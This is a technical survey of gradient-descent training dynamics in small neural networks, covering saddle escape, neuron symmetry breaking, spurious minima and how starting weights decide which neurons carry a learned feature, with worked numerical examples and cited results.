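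To show that training cannot end anywhere else, Li and colleagues classified every point where the gradient is zero. Their landscape theorem covers the setting above (normally distributed inputs, equal teachers at most 90° apart, infinite data) as long as neither student weight is exactly zero. Every such point either matches the teacher, up to swapping the neurons, or is a saddle with a direction of strictly downward curvature. At some saddles, both neurons lie on the midway line, pointing forwards, backwards or in opposite directions. With three or more inputs, there are also saddles where the neurons have separated along a direction that does not affect the teacher's output. None of these points is a poor local minimum, meaning a point that is worse than the best solution but from which no small step lowers the loss.

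They also proved that gradient flow converges to the teacher from almost every starting point, whatever its scale. The exceptions, such as two identical neurons, have probability zero in a random draw. The starting scale can therefore change the path and speed of learning in this model, but not the final mechanism. The model has no lazy solution, because two neurons with fixed output weights can copy the teacher only by matching its directions.

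### How long the split takes

The escape-time theorem measures the time T until the neurons' combined distance from the midway line reaches a small fixed value. Let r be the average starting length of the two neurons and a the starting difference between them along the splitting direction. Then

T = (1/μ)·ln(r^μ/a), up to a bounded error

where the bound does not depend on r, a or the number of inputs d. The formula is easier to read once we follow the separation from the beginning. It already grows while the neurons lengthen, though more slowly than they do, and it has gone from a to roughly a/r^μ when they arrive at the saddle. The rest of T is exponential growth at rate μ from that size.

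When the teachers are at right angles, dividing a by ten while r stays the same adds about 3.9 units of time. Making the whole initialization ten times smaller adds only about 1.6 units, because the neurons then spend longer growing and their separation grows along with them.

The theorem has several conditions:

- The two starting lengths are within a constant factor of each other.
- r is small compared with 1/√d, with some extra room for logarithms.
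- a is at least of the order of r/√d, which is typical of a random draw.
- Both neurons start with a positive component along the midway direction.
- They start on opposite sides of it along the splitting direction.

Independent random draws meet both of the last two conditions only one time in eight, and a full analysis from random starts remains an open problem. The experiments suggest the formula applies more widely. With random starting weights of standard deviation 0.0001 and five seeds per setting, T grew roughly in proportion to ln d, with fitted slopes of 0.48 and 0.55 against a predicted 0.5. Once the neurons had separated, the remaining descent took almost the same time in every dimension, so the extra inputs slowed only the symmetry breaking.

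### The plateau before the proof

The idea that hidden neurons first learn the same thing and then specialize is more than thirty years old. *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks* (Saad and Solla, 1995) derived equations for networks with many inputs and S-shaped activation functions, trained on a fresh example at every step. In its example, a student network with three hidden neurons learned from a teacher network with three, and the overlaps between student and teacher weights started below 10⁻¹².

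All three student neurons soon settled on the same equal mixture of the teachers, and the error plateaued. The tiny starting differences between the neurons then grew until each neuron matched a different teacher. The length of the plateau depended on how asymmetrical the start was and, for small learning rates, was inversely proportional to the learning rate. The time constant of the escape grew roughly in proportion to the number of hidden neurons.

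*Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons* (Fukumizu and Amari, 1999) gives a more general reason for such plateaus. If we duplicate a neuron in the best network with one fewer hidden neuron, and divide its output weight v between the copies as λv and (1 − λ)v, the function is unchanged and the gradient of the larger network is zero for every λ. So each solution of the smaller network becomes a line of stationary points in the larger one. The two-neuron saddle is an example, since any two forward-pointing neurons on the midway line with a total length of 1.51 compute the same function.

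Whether training can leave such a line depends on how the loss changes when the copies move apart. For smooth activation functions, Fukumizu and Amari showed that this depends on a matrix built from the remaining errors, the inputs and the curvature of the activation function. If the matrix has both positive and negative eigenvalues, some way of separating the copies lowers the loss at nearly every point of the line, and every point is a saddle. If all its eigenvalues have the same sign, part of the line consists of local minima and the rest consists of saddles.

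They found both cases in simulations. They started a network with three tanh neurons near one of these local minima and trained it on one example at a time. The error stayed on a plateau for about 50,000 passes through the data, then dropped suddenly as the fluctuations from single examples carried the weights along the line to a saddle. So a group of identical neurons doesn't always separate by the simple exponential growth of the two-neuron case.

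### Poor minima with six or more neurons

Adding neurons can also produce poor minima in which the neurons are not copies of each other. Safran and Shamir (*Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, 2017) studied the same kind of student and teacher, with up to 20 neurons each and the teacher neurons at right angles to one another. For each combination of sizes, they ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starts at a standard scale. Where a run stopped with a clearly nonzero loss, they used exact computer arithmetic to prove that a local minimum lay next to the stopping point.

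| Teacher neurons | Runs ending in a poor minimum, same number of student neurons | One extra student neuron | Two extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | none found | none found |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% | none found |
| 14 | 73.6% | 5.5% | none found |
| 18 | 90% | 36.9% | none found |

They found no poor minima with fewer than six neurons. That fits the two-neuron theorem, though for three to five neurons it is only an observation.

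In the minimum they found with six neurons, five neurons nearly match five teacher neurons, each with a weight of 0.987 along its own teacher. The sixth points away from the remaining teacher neuron instead of matching it, with a weight of −0.60 in that teacher's direction. The other five each have a weight of 0.31 along this direction, so the six weights add up to 0.94, close to the correct total of 1. The network has therefore nearly recovered the linear part of the remaining teacher neuron's contribution, although no single neuron represents that teacher neuron.

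The loss at this minimum is 0.025, so the network still accounts for about 97.5% of the variance in the teacher's output. But it represents the sixth feature in fragments spread over five neurons, whereas nearly all the other runs produced one neuron per feature. No relabelling turns one network into the other. With ten neurons, about a third of seeds led to a poor minimum, so a researcher who studied a single run could easily have seen either kind of network.

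Safran and Shamir also proved that nearly all randomly chosen teachers of these sizes have poor minima once the input dimension is high enough, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles. *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli, 2026) shows that the minima form discrete families and act as attracting points for training on fresh examples. Extra student neurons change the stability of these families and make the exact solutions easier to reach, which agrees with the experiments from 2017.

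### When early alignment leaves too few directions

In *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, Boursier and Flammarion (2024) study ReLU networks that start from small weights and train both layers on a finite data set. As in the two-neuron model, the neurons turn towards a few directions while their weights are still tiny, which is called early alignment. They prove that on some simple data sets, early alignment leaves a network unable to fit the training data, however many neurons it has.

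Three points are enough. Let the input x be −0.95, 0 and 0.95, with targets 1, 0.1 and 1. Two neurons fit these exactly:

ReLU(x + 0.05) + ReLU(−x + 0.05)

Now consider a wide network with small starting weights, and treat the bias as the weight on a constant second input of 1. Early in training, a neuron with a positive output weight turns towards the sum of the inputs on which it is active, each multiplied by its target. If it is active on all three points, this sum is

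1·(−0.95, 1) + 0.1·(0, 1) + 1·(0.95, 1) = (0, 2.1)

So the neuron stops depending on x and keeps only its bias. A neuron that starts active only at x = 0.95 turns towards (0.95, 1). As it turns, it becomes active on the other two points, and then follows the rest of the neurons. Neurons that are inactive on all three points never move, and those with negative output weights stay small.

After alignment, all the useful neurons are active on every training point, so together they can produce only a straight line. They grow until their combined output is the best-fitting line, here the constant 0.7, which is 0.3 too low at each end and 0.6 too high in the middle.

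The error would fall if a neuron with a positive output weight were active at only one end, but alignment has left no such neuron. A neuron with a negative output weight could lower the middle, but it would lower the two ends by at least as much on average, so it would never reduce the loss. Training therefore stops at 0.7. Boursier and Flammarion proved that this happens for a range of similar data sets whenever the starting scale is below a threshold that does not depend on the network's width.

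At the two-neuron saddle, the inputs are normally distributed, so some are always close enough to the boundary where neurons switch on to be affected, however slightly the two neurons separate. In the three-point example, by contrast, every training point is well inside the region where the aligned neurons are active. Moving two of these neurons slightly apart in opposite directions leaves all three outputs unchanged, so nothing makes the separation grow.

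Changing the assumptions can remove the trap. Earlier theorems on infinitely wide networks show that, with infinite data or a smooth activation function, some neurons continue to cover every direction, so there is always one that would reduce the error. The failure also requires each neuron's output weight to start at least as large as the length of its input weights. This keeps the sign of the output weight fixed, because training conserves the imbalance between layers. Without that condition, some signs change early in training and the network fits the three points. But Boursier and Flammarion doubt that dropping the condition works in general. In another experiment, a network without it ended up equivalent to one with five neurons, although fitting the data required eight.

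In this example, the starting scale matters much more than the random seed. Below the threshold, wide networks all give the same outputs on the three points, while a network that starts in the lazy regime can fit them exactly. But with six or more neurons and normally distributed inputs, the seed alone can determine whether a network starting at the same scale finds a good or a poor solution.

In a follow-up, *Simplicity bias and optimization threshold in two-layer ReLU networks* (2024), Boursier and Flammarion proved that, under a restricted data model, a network of any width trained from small random weights stays close to the ordinary least-squares line once the number of examples exceeds the order of d³·log d. When the true relationship is linear and the targets are noisy, that line fits the training data less closely than a network that has fitted the noise, but it predicts new data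 better.

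## How long deep networks stay on the first plateau, and what noise does there

A deep network with small initial weights starts training near a saddle, the point where those weights are all zero. Its output there is almost zero, and the loss barely changes until the weights have grown. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, derived the length of this first plateau, which depends mostly on how many layers start small.

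### The escape law

Their network has any number of layers and a single output. Its layers start at an ordinary scale, except for the first r, whose weights start ε times as large. At ε = 0.01, those layers start at a hundredth of their usual size. The data matter through Γ, the length of the vector E[y·x], where x is the input, y is the target and E is the average over the data. The time needed to leave the plateau is of order

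1/Γ for r = 1, ln(1/ε)/Γ for r = 2, and ε^−(r−2)/Γ for r ≥ 3

| Layers that start small (r) | Order of the escape time at ε = 0.01, Γ = 1 | At ε = 0.001, Γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

These times are orders of magnitude, because the law has an unspecified constant for each r. They are in units of gradient-flow time. At a learning rate of 0.01, one unit is 100 steps, so 10,000 units is a million steps. Layers that start at an ordinary scale affect only the constant, so a twenty-layer network with two small layers follows the same logarithmic law as a two-layer network in which both layers start small.

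A chain of single weights shows where the powers come from. Suppose the r small weights all equal w and the other weights multiply to 1. While the output is small, each small weight grows at the rate Γ·w^(r−1), because the other r − 1 small weights multiply its effect on the output. With r = 1, the weight grows at a constant speed, and with r = 2 it grows exponentially. With r = 3 and Γ = 1, a weight of 0.01 grows at a rate of 0.0001. It takes 50 units of time to reach 0.02, 25 more to reach 0.04 and 12.5 more to reach 0.08, so the first doubling takes about half of the plateau. With r = 4, the first doubling takes about three quarters of it.

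The two-neuron model behaves like the case r = 1. Its output weights were fixed at 1, and its neurons reached the saddle in about the same time no matter how small their initial weights were.

### Why the small layers grow together

The chain calculation assumes that the small weights stay equal. In a real network, one layer could lag behind the others and keep blocking the signal. This cannot happen in linear and ReLU networks, because gradient flow conserves the imbalance between neighbouring layers. With smooth activation functions such as tanh, gradient flow does not conserve it exactly.

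Rawal and DeWeese found an exact formula for the drift. For an activation function σ and a neuron whose summed input is z, the drift depends on

z·σ′(z) − σ(z)

This quantity is zero for linear and ReLU neurons. For tanh it is about −(2/3)z³ when z is small, which at z = 0.01 is about 1/15,000 of the neuron's activity. The imbalance therefore stays nearly constant while activity is low, which is enough to make the weights nearly equal in relative terms as they grow. For example, if two weights start at 0.010 and 0.012, their squares differ by 0.000044. If that difference stays constant, the larger weight is at 0.1002 when the smaller one reaches 0.1.

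The proof also requires the layers to align, so it uses a matrix version of the same formula. Near the saddle, each layer's gradient is nearly a rank-one matrix that strengthens the path from input to output. As the first layer grows, the network's correlation with the target rises, which makes that layer grow faster. Meanwhile, the ordinary-sized layers hardly change.

The theorem has several conditions:

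- The activation function is smooth, passes through zero and has a positive slope there. Tanh, GELU and SiLU qualify, but ReLU does not.
- Training is gradient flow on the squared error.
- The inputs average zero and do not have extremely heavy tails.
- Γ is above zero, so the target has some linear correlation with the input.
- The linear part of the starting network already correlates positively with the target.

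XOR does not satisfy the condition on Γ. When its inputs are coded as −1 and 1, neither input correlates with the answer, so any escape from the plateau must come from weaker, nonlinear effects on a different timescale.

The last condition depends on the random draw. Reversing the sign of every output weight reverses the starting correlation, so at most half of ordinary random draws satisfy it. For example, if a chain of two weights starts at 0.01 and −0.01 and the target requires a positive product, both weights shrink towards zero and never leave the saddle. A random draw has probability zero of producing exactly opposite weights, but the theorem gives no escape time for any draw that fails the condition.

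Experiments support the law where it applies. Rawal and DeWeese trained tanh networks with r from 1 to 6 and set each constant using the escape time at the smallest starting scale. The law then closely predicted the escape times at the other scales. On real images, constants set with MNIST digits also predicted escape times on CIFAR-10.

### Several features can leave together

Rawal and DeWeese proved that, in a network with a single output, the linear parts of all the target's features grow together during the first escape, rather than one feature at a time. Near the saddle the network is almost linear, so its output is close to a weighted sum of the inputs. These weights grow along one direction, given by E[y·x], however many features contribute to it.

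Suppose the target is 3·tanh(x₁) + tanh(x₂), with independent normal inputs of equal variance. Once the weights have grown well beyond their starting size, the network's correlations with the two features stay close to a ratio of 3 to 1, so the network does not pick up the stronger feature before the weaker one as it leaves the plateau.

The features can also delay each other. Γ is the length of a sum of vectors, one per feature. If two features are equally strong, Γ is 1.41 times the strength of one when they are at right angles but only 0.17 times at 170°, so the plateau lasts about eight times as long at 170°. Across 18 conditions, predictions from Γ were off by 0.8% on average, while predictions from the sum of the strengths, ignoring direction, were off by 49%.

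The result covers only the linear part of each feature and only the first escape. Neurons may still specialize afterwards, as they did in the two-neuron model.

### Why other networks learn in steps

Other networks that start small do learn one component at a time. Their loss curves look like staircases because training passes near a series of saddles, a pattern called saddle-to-saddle learning. Jacot, Ged and colleagues conjectured in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (2021) that deep linear networks learn maps of increasing rank in this way. They proved a theorem about the path between the first two saddles and supported the rest with experiments.

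For two layers, an older formula gives the timing. As Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, restate it, a component of strength s that starts at a small value w₀ has grown by time t to

s/(1 + (s/w₀ − 1)·e^(−2st))

Suppose a network has to output 3x₁ and x₂ separately. With several outputs, the input-output correlation is a matrix, which can have several components, each with its own growth rate. If both components start at a millionth, the stronger is half learned at time 2.5, when the weaker has reached only 0.00014, and the weaker is half learned at time 6.9. If the network instead has to output the single number 3x₁ + x₂, the correlation is a single vector, so there is only one component, of strength √10, and the network learns it in one stage.

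Even with one output, learning can proceed in steps if the neurons cannot turn towards a shared direction. In the squared-weights model of linear regression, each neuron receives only one input. When it learns 3x₁ + x₂ from small initial weights, the first coefficient grows three times as fast as the second, so the model learns the first before the second.

Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, describe such staircases in two-layer networks as a race. Neurons that are still tiny turn, independently of one another, towards whatever part of the target the network has not yet learned. Each grows at a rate set by how well it matches that part. The first to reach full size joins the active neurons, which together reduce the loss as far as they can, and the race restarts on what remains. A neuron of starting size q has to accumulate a total match of

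ln(1/q) for κ = 2, or (q^−(κ−2) − 1)/(κ − 2) for κ > 2

where κ is the number of small weights multiplied together in its contribution. At q = 0.01, this gives 4.6 for κ = 2 and 99 for κ = 3, much like the escape law for two and three small layers. Kunin and colleagues proved that their procedure matches gradient flow in the limit of tiny starting weights for a two-layer model with one input per neuron. A general proof is still missing.

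A network's activation function also affects whether learning is stepwise. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, show that a wide network can behave exactly like a narrower one, for instance when some of its units (neurons, image filters or attention heads) are zero or proportional to others, and that it keeps doing so under gradient flow. Learning is stepwise only if training starts near such a network and escapes along a path that adds one or a few units at a time.

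In linear networks, the data separate the steps, because stronger components grow faster in every neuron. In networks whose units are quadratic in their input weights, the random starting weights separate them. The simplest model of that case is a unit that grows at a rate equal to its own size squared. If two such units start at 0.010 and 0.008, the larger reaches 1 at time 99, when the smaller is still at 0.038. The larger unit started 25% ahead and is now 26 times the size of the smaller, whereas under exponential growth it would have stayed 25% ahead. Zhang and colleagues confirmed a consequence of this in linear self-attention, a simplified transformer layer, where adding attention heads shortened the plateaus because the largest starting values were then closer together. Adding neurons to a linear network had little effect.

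Tanh networks, which Rawal and DeWeese used in most of their experiments, meet only some of these requirements. Tanh is nearly linear close to zero, so the neurons soon share a direction. But if neurons have proportional weights, those weights do not stay proportional as they grow, so nothing keeps the network near a narrower network. Zhang and colleagues therefore expect no regular staircase in tanh networks.

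In deep ReLU networks, the first escape is biased towards simple solutions. In *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026) proved that along the best escape direction, the largest component of layer ℓ's weights is at least ℓ^¼ times any other, so at least twice as large in layer 16. The paper describes training as moving to another saddle with a lower loss if the resulting solution is too simple to fit the data.

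The nonlinear part of a target can also produce steps in learning, a possibility the joint-escape theorem leaves open. *SGD Learning on Neural Networks* reports a proof that, for a class of targets with normally distributed inputs, a two-layer network finds the relevant inputs one group after another. So a network could show both joint escape and stepwise learning at different times.

### Two sources of randomness

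The starting weights are drawn once, and the draw affects the constant in the escape law and can determine which unit grows first. The choice of examples for each batch adds noise at every training step, and according to theory this noise has two opposite effects.

Noise can speed up escape from saddles. Rawal and DeWeese cite Du and colleagues (2017), who showed that gradient descent without noise can take exponentially long to pass a series of saddles, and Jin and colleagues (2017), who showed that small random perturbations make escape efficient if the loss curves downwards in some direction.

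A simple case shows why the difference is so large. Suppose training has to pass ten saddles, and at each one a different weight has to grow to about 1. All ten weights start at 0.001. The weight needed at the current saddle grows exponentially at rate 1, while those needed later shrink at the same rate. The first wait is 6.9 units of time. By then the next weight has shrunk to a millionth, so the second wait is 13.8. The waits keep doubling and add up to about 7,000. If noise keeps every weight at 0.001 or above until it is needed, each wait is at most 6.9 and the total is at most 69.

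This argument does not directly apply to the first plateau of a deep network. With three or more small layers, the loss has no downward curvature at the saddle. Batch noise is also weakest there, because each example's gradient is multiplied by the other small weights, so the differences between examples shrink along with the average gradient.

Batch noise can even hold a network at a symmetric point. Corlouer and colleagues describe work by Chen and colleagues (2023) on this effect, called stochastic collapse. Gradient noise can pull a network towards simpler subnetworks, in which some neurons vanish or become redundant. No batch can separate identical neurons, so the noise that drives neurons apart disappears as they become alike.

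Suppose each batch multiplies the difference between two neurons by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. In a typical run the difference shrinks towards zero, because one step of each kind multiplies it by 0.9, even though the average factor is 1.05. Perturbations of the kind Jin and colleagues studied don't fade as the neurons become alike, so they can keep the neurons from merging. Whether noise helps or hinders symmetry breaking depends on whether it persists in the direction that separates the neurons.

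In the experiments closest to the first plateau, batch noise mainly changed the timing of learning. Rawal and DeWeese found that their predictions on image data still held with small-batch training. Corlouer and colleagues trained a six-layer linear network with and without batch noise, and it learned five components in the same order both times, but more slowly with noise. For networks with balanced and aligned layers, their continuous-time model of the noise gives the same final solution as gradient flow. If the targets are noisy, the weights instead keep fluctuating around that solution.

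Results in other settings are mixed. According to Corlouer and colleagues' survey of earlier work, Pesme and colleagues (2021) showed that noise leads the one-input-per-neuron linear model to sparser solutions than gradient flow does. Vyas and colleagues (2024) instead found that image networks and transformers trained on fresh data reached the same solution after a noisy phase as with little noise throughout. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) adds that noisy, finite steps can erase effects of the starting weights that smoother training may preserve.

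### When a delay changes the mechanism

Rawal and DeWeese point out that training always ends, and that the final model lacks whatever the network has not learned by then. An initialization that only delays when the network learns a component could therefore change the final model's mechanism.

For example, suppose we stop training the network with outputs 3x₁ and x₂ at time 4.5. If both components started at one millionth, the network has learned the stronger one fully and less than 1% of the weaker one. If they started at 0.1, it has learned both almost completely. But the network with the smaller start still gets its second output wrong on the training data, so an experimenter would see the high loss and consider its training unfinished. Further training would remove the difference between the two networks.

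A missing component is harder to notice if it contributes little to the loss. Kunin and colleagues trained a network to add whole numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by 20. They represented each number as a pattern of three waves, with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5, and the network learned the waves from strongest to weakest. The loss due to each wave is proportional to its strength squared, so the first two account for about 95% of the initial loss. The lower bound on the wait for a wave is proportional to the inverse cube of its strength, so halving the strength multiplies the bound by eight if the unused neurons are equally small. A run that stopped before the network learned the third wave would look nearly finished. The network would use the same method as a complete one, but with one wave missing.

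Stopping training on a plateau can leave a network with a simpler but coherent strategy. At the saddles that Zhang and colleagues describe, the network computes exactly what a narrower network could. Boyd-Meredith, Holobetz and Saxe (2025), in *Stage-like Emergence of Task Strategies in Animals and in Neural Networks*, likewise link the successive strategies that a network appears to adopt to saddles where learning slows. A plateau alone does not prove that the network has learned such a strategy, since Zhang and colleagues leave open whether other kinds of saddle exist.

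A component's delay becomes permanent if faster components remove the error first. In the squared-weights example, the second coefficient completed the fit almost by itself when the initialization was small, whereas both coefficients contributed when it was larger. With the small initialization, further training would not have raised the first coefficient, because no error was left to drive it.

Larger networks can also leave a useful feature unlearned when an easier one is enough. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) tested data in which a simple feature and several complex ones each predicted the class perfectly. The networks still classified perfectly after the complex features were scrambled, but did no better than chance after the simple one was. In one of the data sets, MNIST-CIFAR, each image joins an easy digit to a harder photograph, and either one identifies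 the class.

Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, used repeated rounds of training to push networks towards further features. Information about the photograph was much harder to recover from the middle layers of networks from early rounds than from late ones. This suggests that the early networks had learned less about the photograph, rather than learning about it and leaving that knowledge unused. The two experiments show that a network can reach perfect training accuracy without a feature that it could have learned, so a low loss does not rule out a missing component. Neither experiment shows that a different starting scale would have changed which feature the networks learned.

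## Which neurons end up carrying a learned feature

In the two-neuron model, each student neuron ends up matching one teacher neuron, so the seed can only change which student matches which teacher. When a network has more neurons than its task needs, several neurons can share the same feature in any proportion. Two results from 2026 show how the starting weights set these proportions in networks that learn the same function.

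### Many exact fits to a linear target

Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues (2026), in *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks*, trained two-layer ReLU networks without biases on a linear target. Suppose the target is simply the first input, x₁. Two neurons can compute it as

ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁)

With two neurons this is the only exact fit, apart from swapping and rescaling them. Four neurons can also do it like this:

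½·ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ½·ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) + ½·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ½·ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

The first two terms add up to (x₁ + x₂)/2 and the last two to (x₁ − x₂)/2, so the total is x₁. Each neuron points 45° away from the nearer of the two directions in the two-neuron fit. The same construction works at any angle below 90°, so there are infinitely many exact fits at every width of four or more.

The gradient is zero at all of these fits, and a network that starts at one stays there. The loss therefore doesn't favour neurons that respond to x₁ over neurons that respond to x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, but the fits differ in the size of their weights. If we measure a neuron's contribution by |a|·|w|, the size of its output weight times the length of its input weight vector, the contributions sum to 2 in the aligned fit and 2.83 in the 45° fit, so weight decay would favour the aligned fit.

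Tsikouras and colleagues proved that weight decay isn't needed if the starting weights are small enough. Training both layers on one example at a time then brings every neuron close to the target direction if its output weight is positive, and close to the opposite direction if it is negative.

### Alignment, then growth

As in the two-neuron model, the error is almost equal to the target while the weights are tiny. A ReLU neuron only receives a gradient from inputs that activate it. The inputs come from a normal distribution in which x and −x are equally likely. For a linear target, both would contribute the same gradient, but exactly one of them activates the neuron. Every neuron therefore receives half the gradient it would receive if all inputs activated it, and this gradient moves it towards its final direction, whatever its initial direction.

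Let A be the size of a neuron's output weight and B the component of its input weights along its final direction. For a target of strength 1, each grows at a rate set by the other:

A grows at the rate B/2, and B grows at the rate A/2

The sum A + B therefore grows like e^(t/2), while the difference A − B shrinks like e^(−t/2), so A and B are soon both close to half the sum. The other components of the input weights have almost no gradient and stay near their starting size, so the neuron turns towards its final direction as B grows.

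The output is still negligible when this alignment phase ends. In the growth phase, neurons with the same sign of output weight are active on nearly the same inputs and are updated using the same error, so they all grow by nearly the same factor. Their total contribution P grows at a rate of about P·(1 − P) and levels off at 1. Neurons pointing the opposite way are active on almost entirely different inputs and hardly interfere. Most of the proof shows that growth doesn't undo the alignment.

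### A neuron's share

The equations for A and B also give the allocation. At the end of the alignment phase, a neuron's contribution is close to A·B, which is proportional to the square of its starting value of A + B. The growth phase multiplies all the contributions by about the same factor, so the shares no longer change much. Among neurons with the same sign of output weight,

share of a neuron = (A + B)² ÷ the sum of (A + B)² over those neurons

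with A and B taken before training.

Suppose two neurons each have an output weight of 0.010 and an input weight vector of length 0.010, so they start with equal contributions. Their input weight vectors have components of 0.002 and −0.004 along the target direction. Adding each neuron's output weight to its component gives 0.012 and 0.006. The squares of these sums are in the ratio 4 to 1, so the first neuron gets 80% of the learned feature and the second gets 20%.

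| | A | B | Angle to the target direction | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 at the start | 0.010 | 0.002 | 78° | 0.0001 |
| Neuron 1 at time 6 | 0.121 | 0.120 | 5° | 0.0146 |
| Neuron 2 at the start | 0.010 | −0.004 | 114° | 0.0001 |
| Neuron 2 at time 6 | 0.061 | 0.060 | 9° | 0.0037 |

By time 6 the network has learned less than 2% of the target, but the shares are already 80% and 20%. Neuron 2 initially points away from the target and still turns towards it, but it starts late and never catches up.

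Making all the starting weights ten times smaller leaves the ratio at 4 to 1, so within the small-weight regime the shares depend on the seed and not on the scale. The sum of squared weights doesn't determine the shares either, because one neuron can be split into two that point the same way without changing that sum. In the squared-weights regression model, weight size also left the split undetermined when two inputs were identical, and the split again followed the squares of the starting weights.

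### Testing the rule

Tsikouras and colleagues tested the rule in networks of 4, 16 and 64 neurons with 20 inputs, using 20 seeds at each width. All the neurons started with equal contributions. Every run fitted the target, and at each width the median neuron ended within a factor of about 1.09 of its predicted share. Guessing equal shares is typically off by a factor of 1.2 to 1.35.

They then varied the starting scale in networks of 16 neurons, counting a run as fitted if its loss fell to a millionth within 30,000 updates. For each run, they measured the angle of the worst-aligned neuron at fitting, or at the end if the run never fitted. The angle below is the median over 20 seeds.

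| Scale setting (starting weights are proportional to it) | Runs that fitted | Worst neuron's angle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 20 of 20 | 0.2° |
| 0.003 | 20 of 20 | 0.3° |
| 0.01 | 20 of 20 | 0.8° |
| 0.03 | 20 of 20 | 2.1° |
| 0.1 | none | 6° |
| 0.3 | none | 17° |
| 1 | none | 44° |

The zeros in the lower rows may not be as bad as they look. Near an aligned fit, the loss can rise as slowly as the cube of the angle. Neurons 6° off may add less than a ten-thousandth to the loss, so a run could miss the threshold while predicting almost perfectly. The angles are more informative, and they grow steadily with the starting scale.

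With standard Xavier initialization, which scales the random weights by the sizes of the layers they connect, no run fitted within 15,000 updates, and the worst neuron was typically 105° from its predicted direction. *When Both Layers Learn* (Tinaz, Xie and Soltanolkotabi, 2026) reports a similar result for four neurons trained on a linear target. No single neuron aligned with the target, but the neurons with positive output weights added up to the target direction and those with negative ones to its opposite. The neurons in the 45° fit add up in the same way. So getting every neuron to align depends on starting with weights well below the usual scale, and nobody has yet proved what happens at larger scales.

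The learning rate also matters, because the rule is derived in the limit of small steps. All runs fitted at normalized rates up to 0.01, 11 of 20 fitted at 0.03, and every run diverged at 0.3. The typical error in a neuron's share fell from about 13% at a rate of 0.01 to 4% at 0.0001.

The theorem assumes normally distributed inputs with equal variance in every direction. In simulations, the rule also held for other symmetric input distributions and for an S-shaped target (tanh) that the network could only approximate. Unequal variances made the target harder to fit. When the target lay along the direction of least variance and the greatest variance was ten times as large, no run fit it within 40,000 updates. Noise in the targets affected the neurons' shares less than their directions. With noise a tenth the size of the signal, very long training turned the worst neuron to about 25° from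 its direction, while the typical share changed by less than 3%.

### Equal features, unequal scales

Under the allocation rule, a neuron's share of the feature depends on the relative scale of its output and input weights. If two neurons are at right angles to the target, B is zero for both. Suppose one has an output weight of 0.01 and input weights of length 0.01, and the other has 0.02 and 0.005. Their contributions are equal and could even have the same direction, yet the rule gives the second neuron 80% of the feature. Its ratio of output to input weights is outside the theorem's conditions, but the rule still predicted shares well in simulations where these ratios varied widely.

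In *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks*, Wang (2026) tested an extreme case of this effect. The target is a single ReLU neuron. Eight student neurons all start in the same direction, 45° from the target, with a contribution of 1/8 each. Rescaling the layers within each neuron therefore leaves the starting function unchanged.

Rescaling changes the neuron's imbalance, a² − |w|², which gradient flow conserves. The imbalance controls how fast the neuron turns. The gradient on its input weights is proportional to a, and a shorter weight vector turns faster under the same gradient, so the turning speed is proportional to a/|w|. The neuron's contribution changes at a speed proportional to a² + |w|², which does not depend on which layer is larger.

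A neuron with an imbalance of +32 and a contribution of 1/8 has an output weight of 5.66 and input weights of length 0.022. With an imbalance of −32, the two values are swapped. For the same error, the first neuron's input weights change direction about 65,000 times as fast as the second's.

Kunin and colleagues derived these equations in *Get rich quick* (2024) to explain how relative scale affects ReLU networks. When the output weights are large relative to the input weights, a tiny movement of the input weights can change which inputs activate each neuron. When the input weights are larger, the neurons change direction only if their starting directions cannot fit the data, and then after a delay that grows with the imbalance. Relative scale also mattered in an image classifier, where changing the first layer's starting scale changed how closely its filters resembled edge detectors, while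 accuracy remained comparable.

Kunin and colleagues mostly changed the balance between whole layers, while Wang gave different neurons different imbalances. When all eight neurons have the same imbalance, they stay identical, and each ends with an eighth of the feature. When one neuron has an imbalance of +32 and the other seven have −32, the first ends with the whole feature and the others' contributions fall to zero. The two networks compute the same function as each other at the start of training and again at the end.

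### Why the slower neurons never catch up

A slow neuron trained alone always learns the feature by aligning with the target, but it needs time proportional to the imbalance D, whereas a fast neuron needs time proportional to 1/D. One might therefore expect the seven slow neurons to align later and take over part of the feature.

The seven slow neurons never reach the target direction, because all eight neurons learn from the same error. The fast neuron turns to the target almost at once, and its contribution grows. The old direction, 45° away, now only adds error, so the contributions of the other seven shrink. As the network approaches an exact fit, the error decays exponentially at a rate proportional to D. The slow neurons' turning speed is proportional to the error and to 1/D, so their total remaining turn, even over unlimited time, is of order 1/D². In the simulation with D = 32, it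 was about a millionth of a radian. Since they stay about 45° from the target, an exact fit requires their contributions to be zero.

Wang proved this for starting angles up to 60° and imbalances above a threshold that depends on the number of neurons. The proof covers gradient flow and gradient descent with small steps, again assuming normally distributed inputs. Weight decay of strength 0.01 would remove only about 1.4% of the imbalance by the time the fast neuron has taken over.

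The outcome is similar with less symmetrical starts. In another experiment, eight neurons with different directions learned two features at once. The two neurons given the positive imbalance learned the features, whether they were neurons 1 and 4 or neurons 2 and 3, in all 20 seeds at each of three imbalances. When both fast neurons started nearer to the same feature, they took one feature each in only 15 to 17 of the 20 seeds, and in some of the other runs slower neurons kept part of the second feature.

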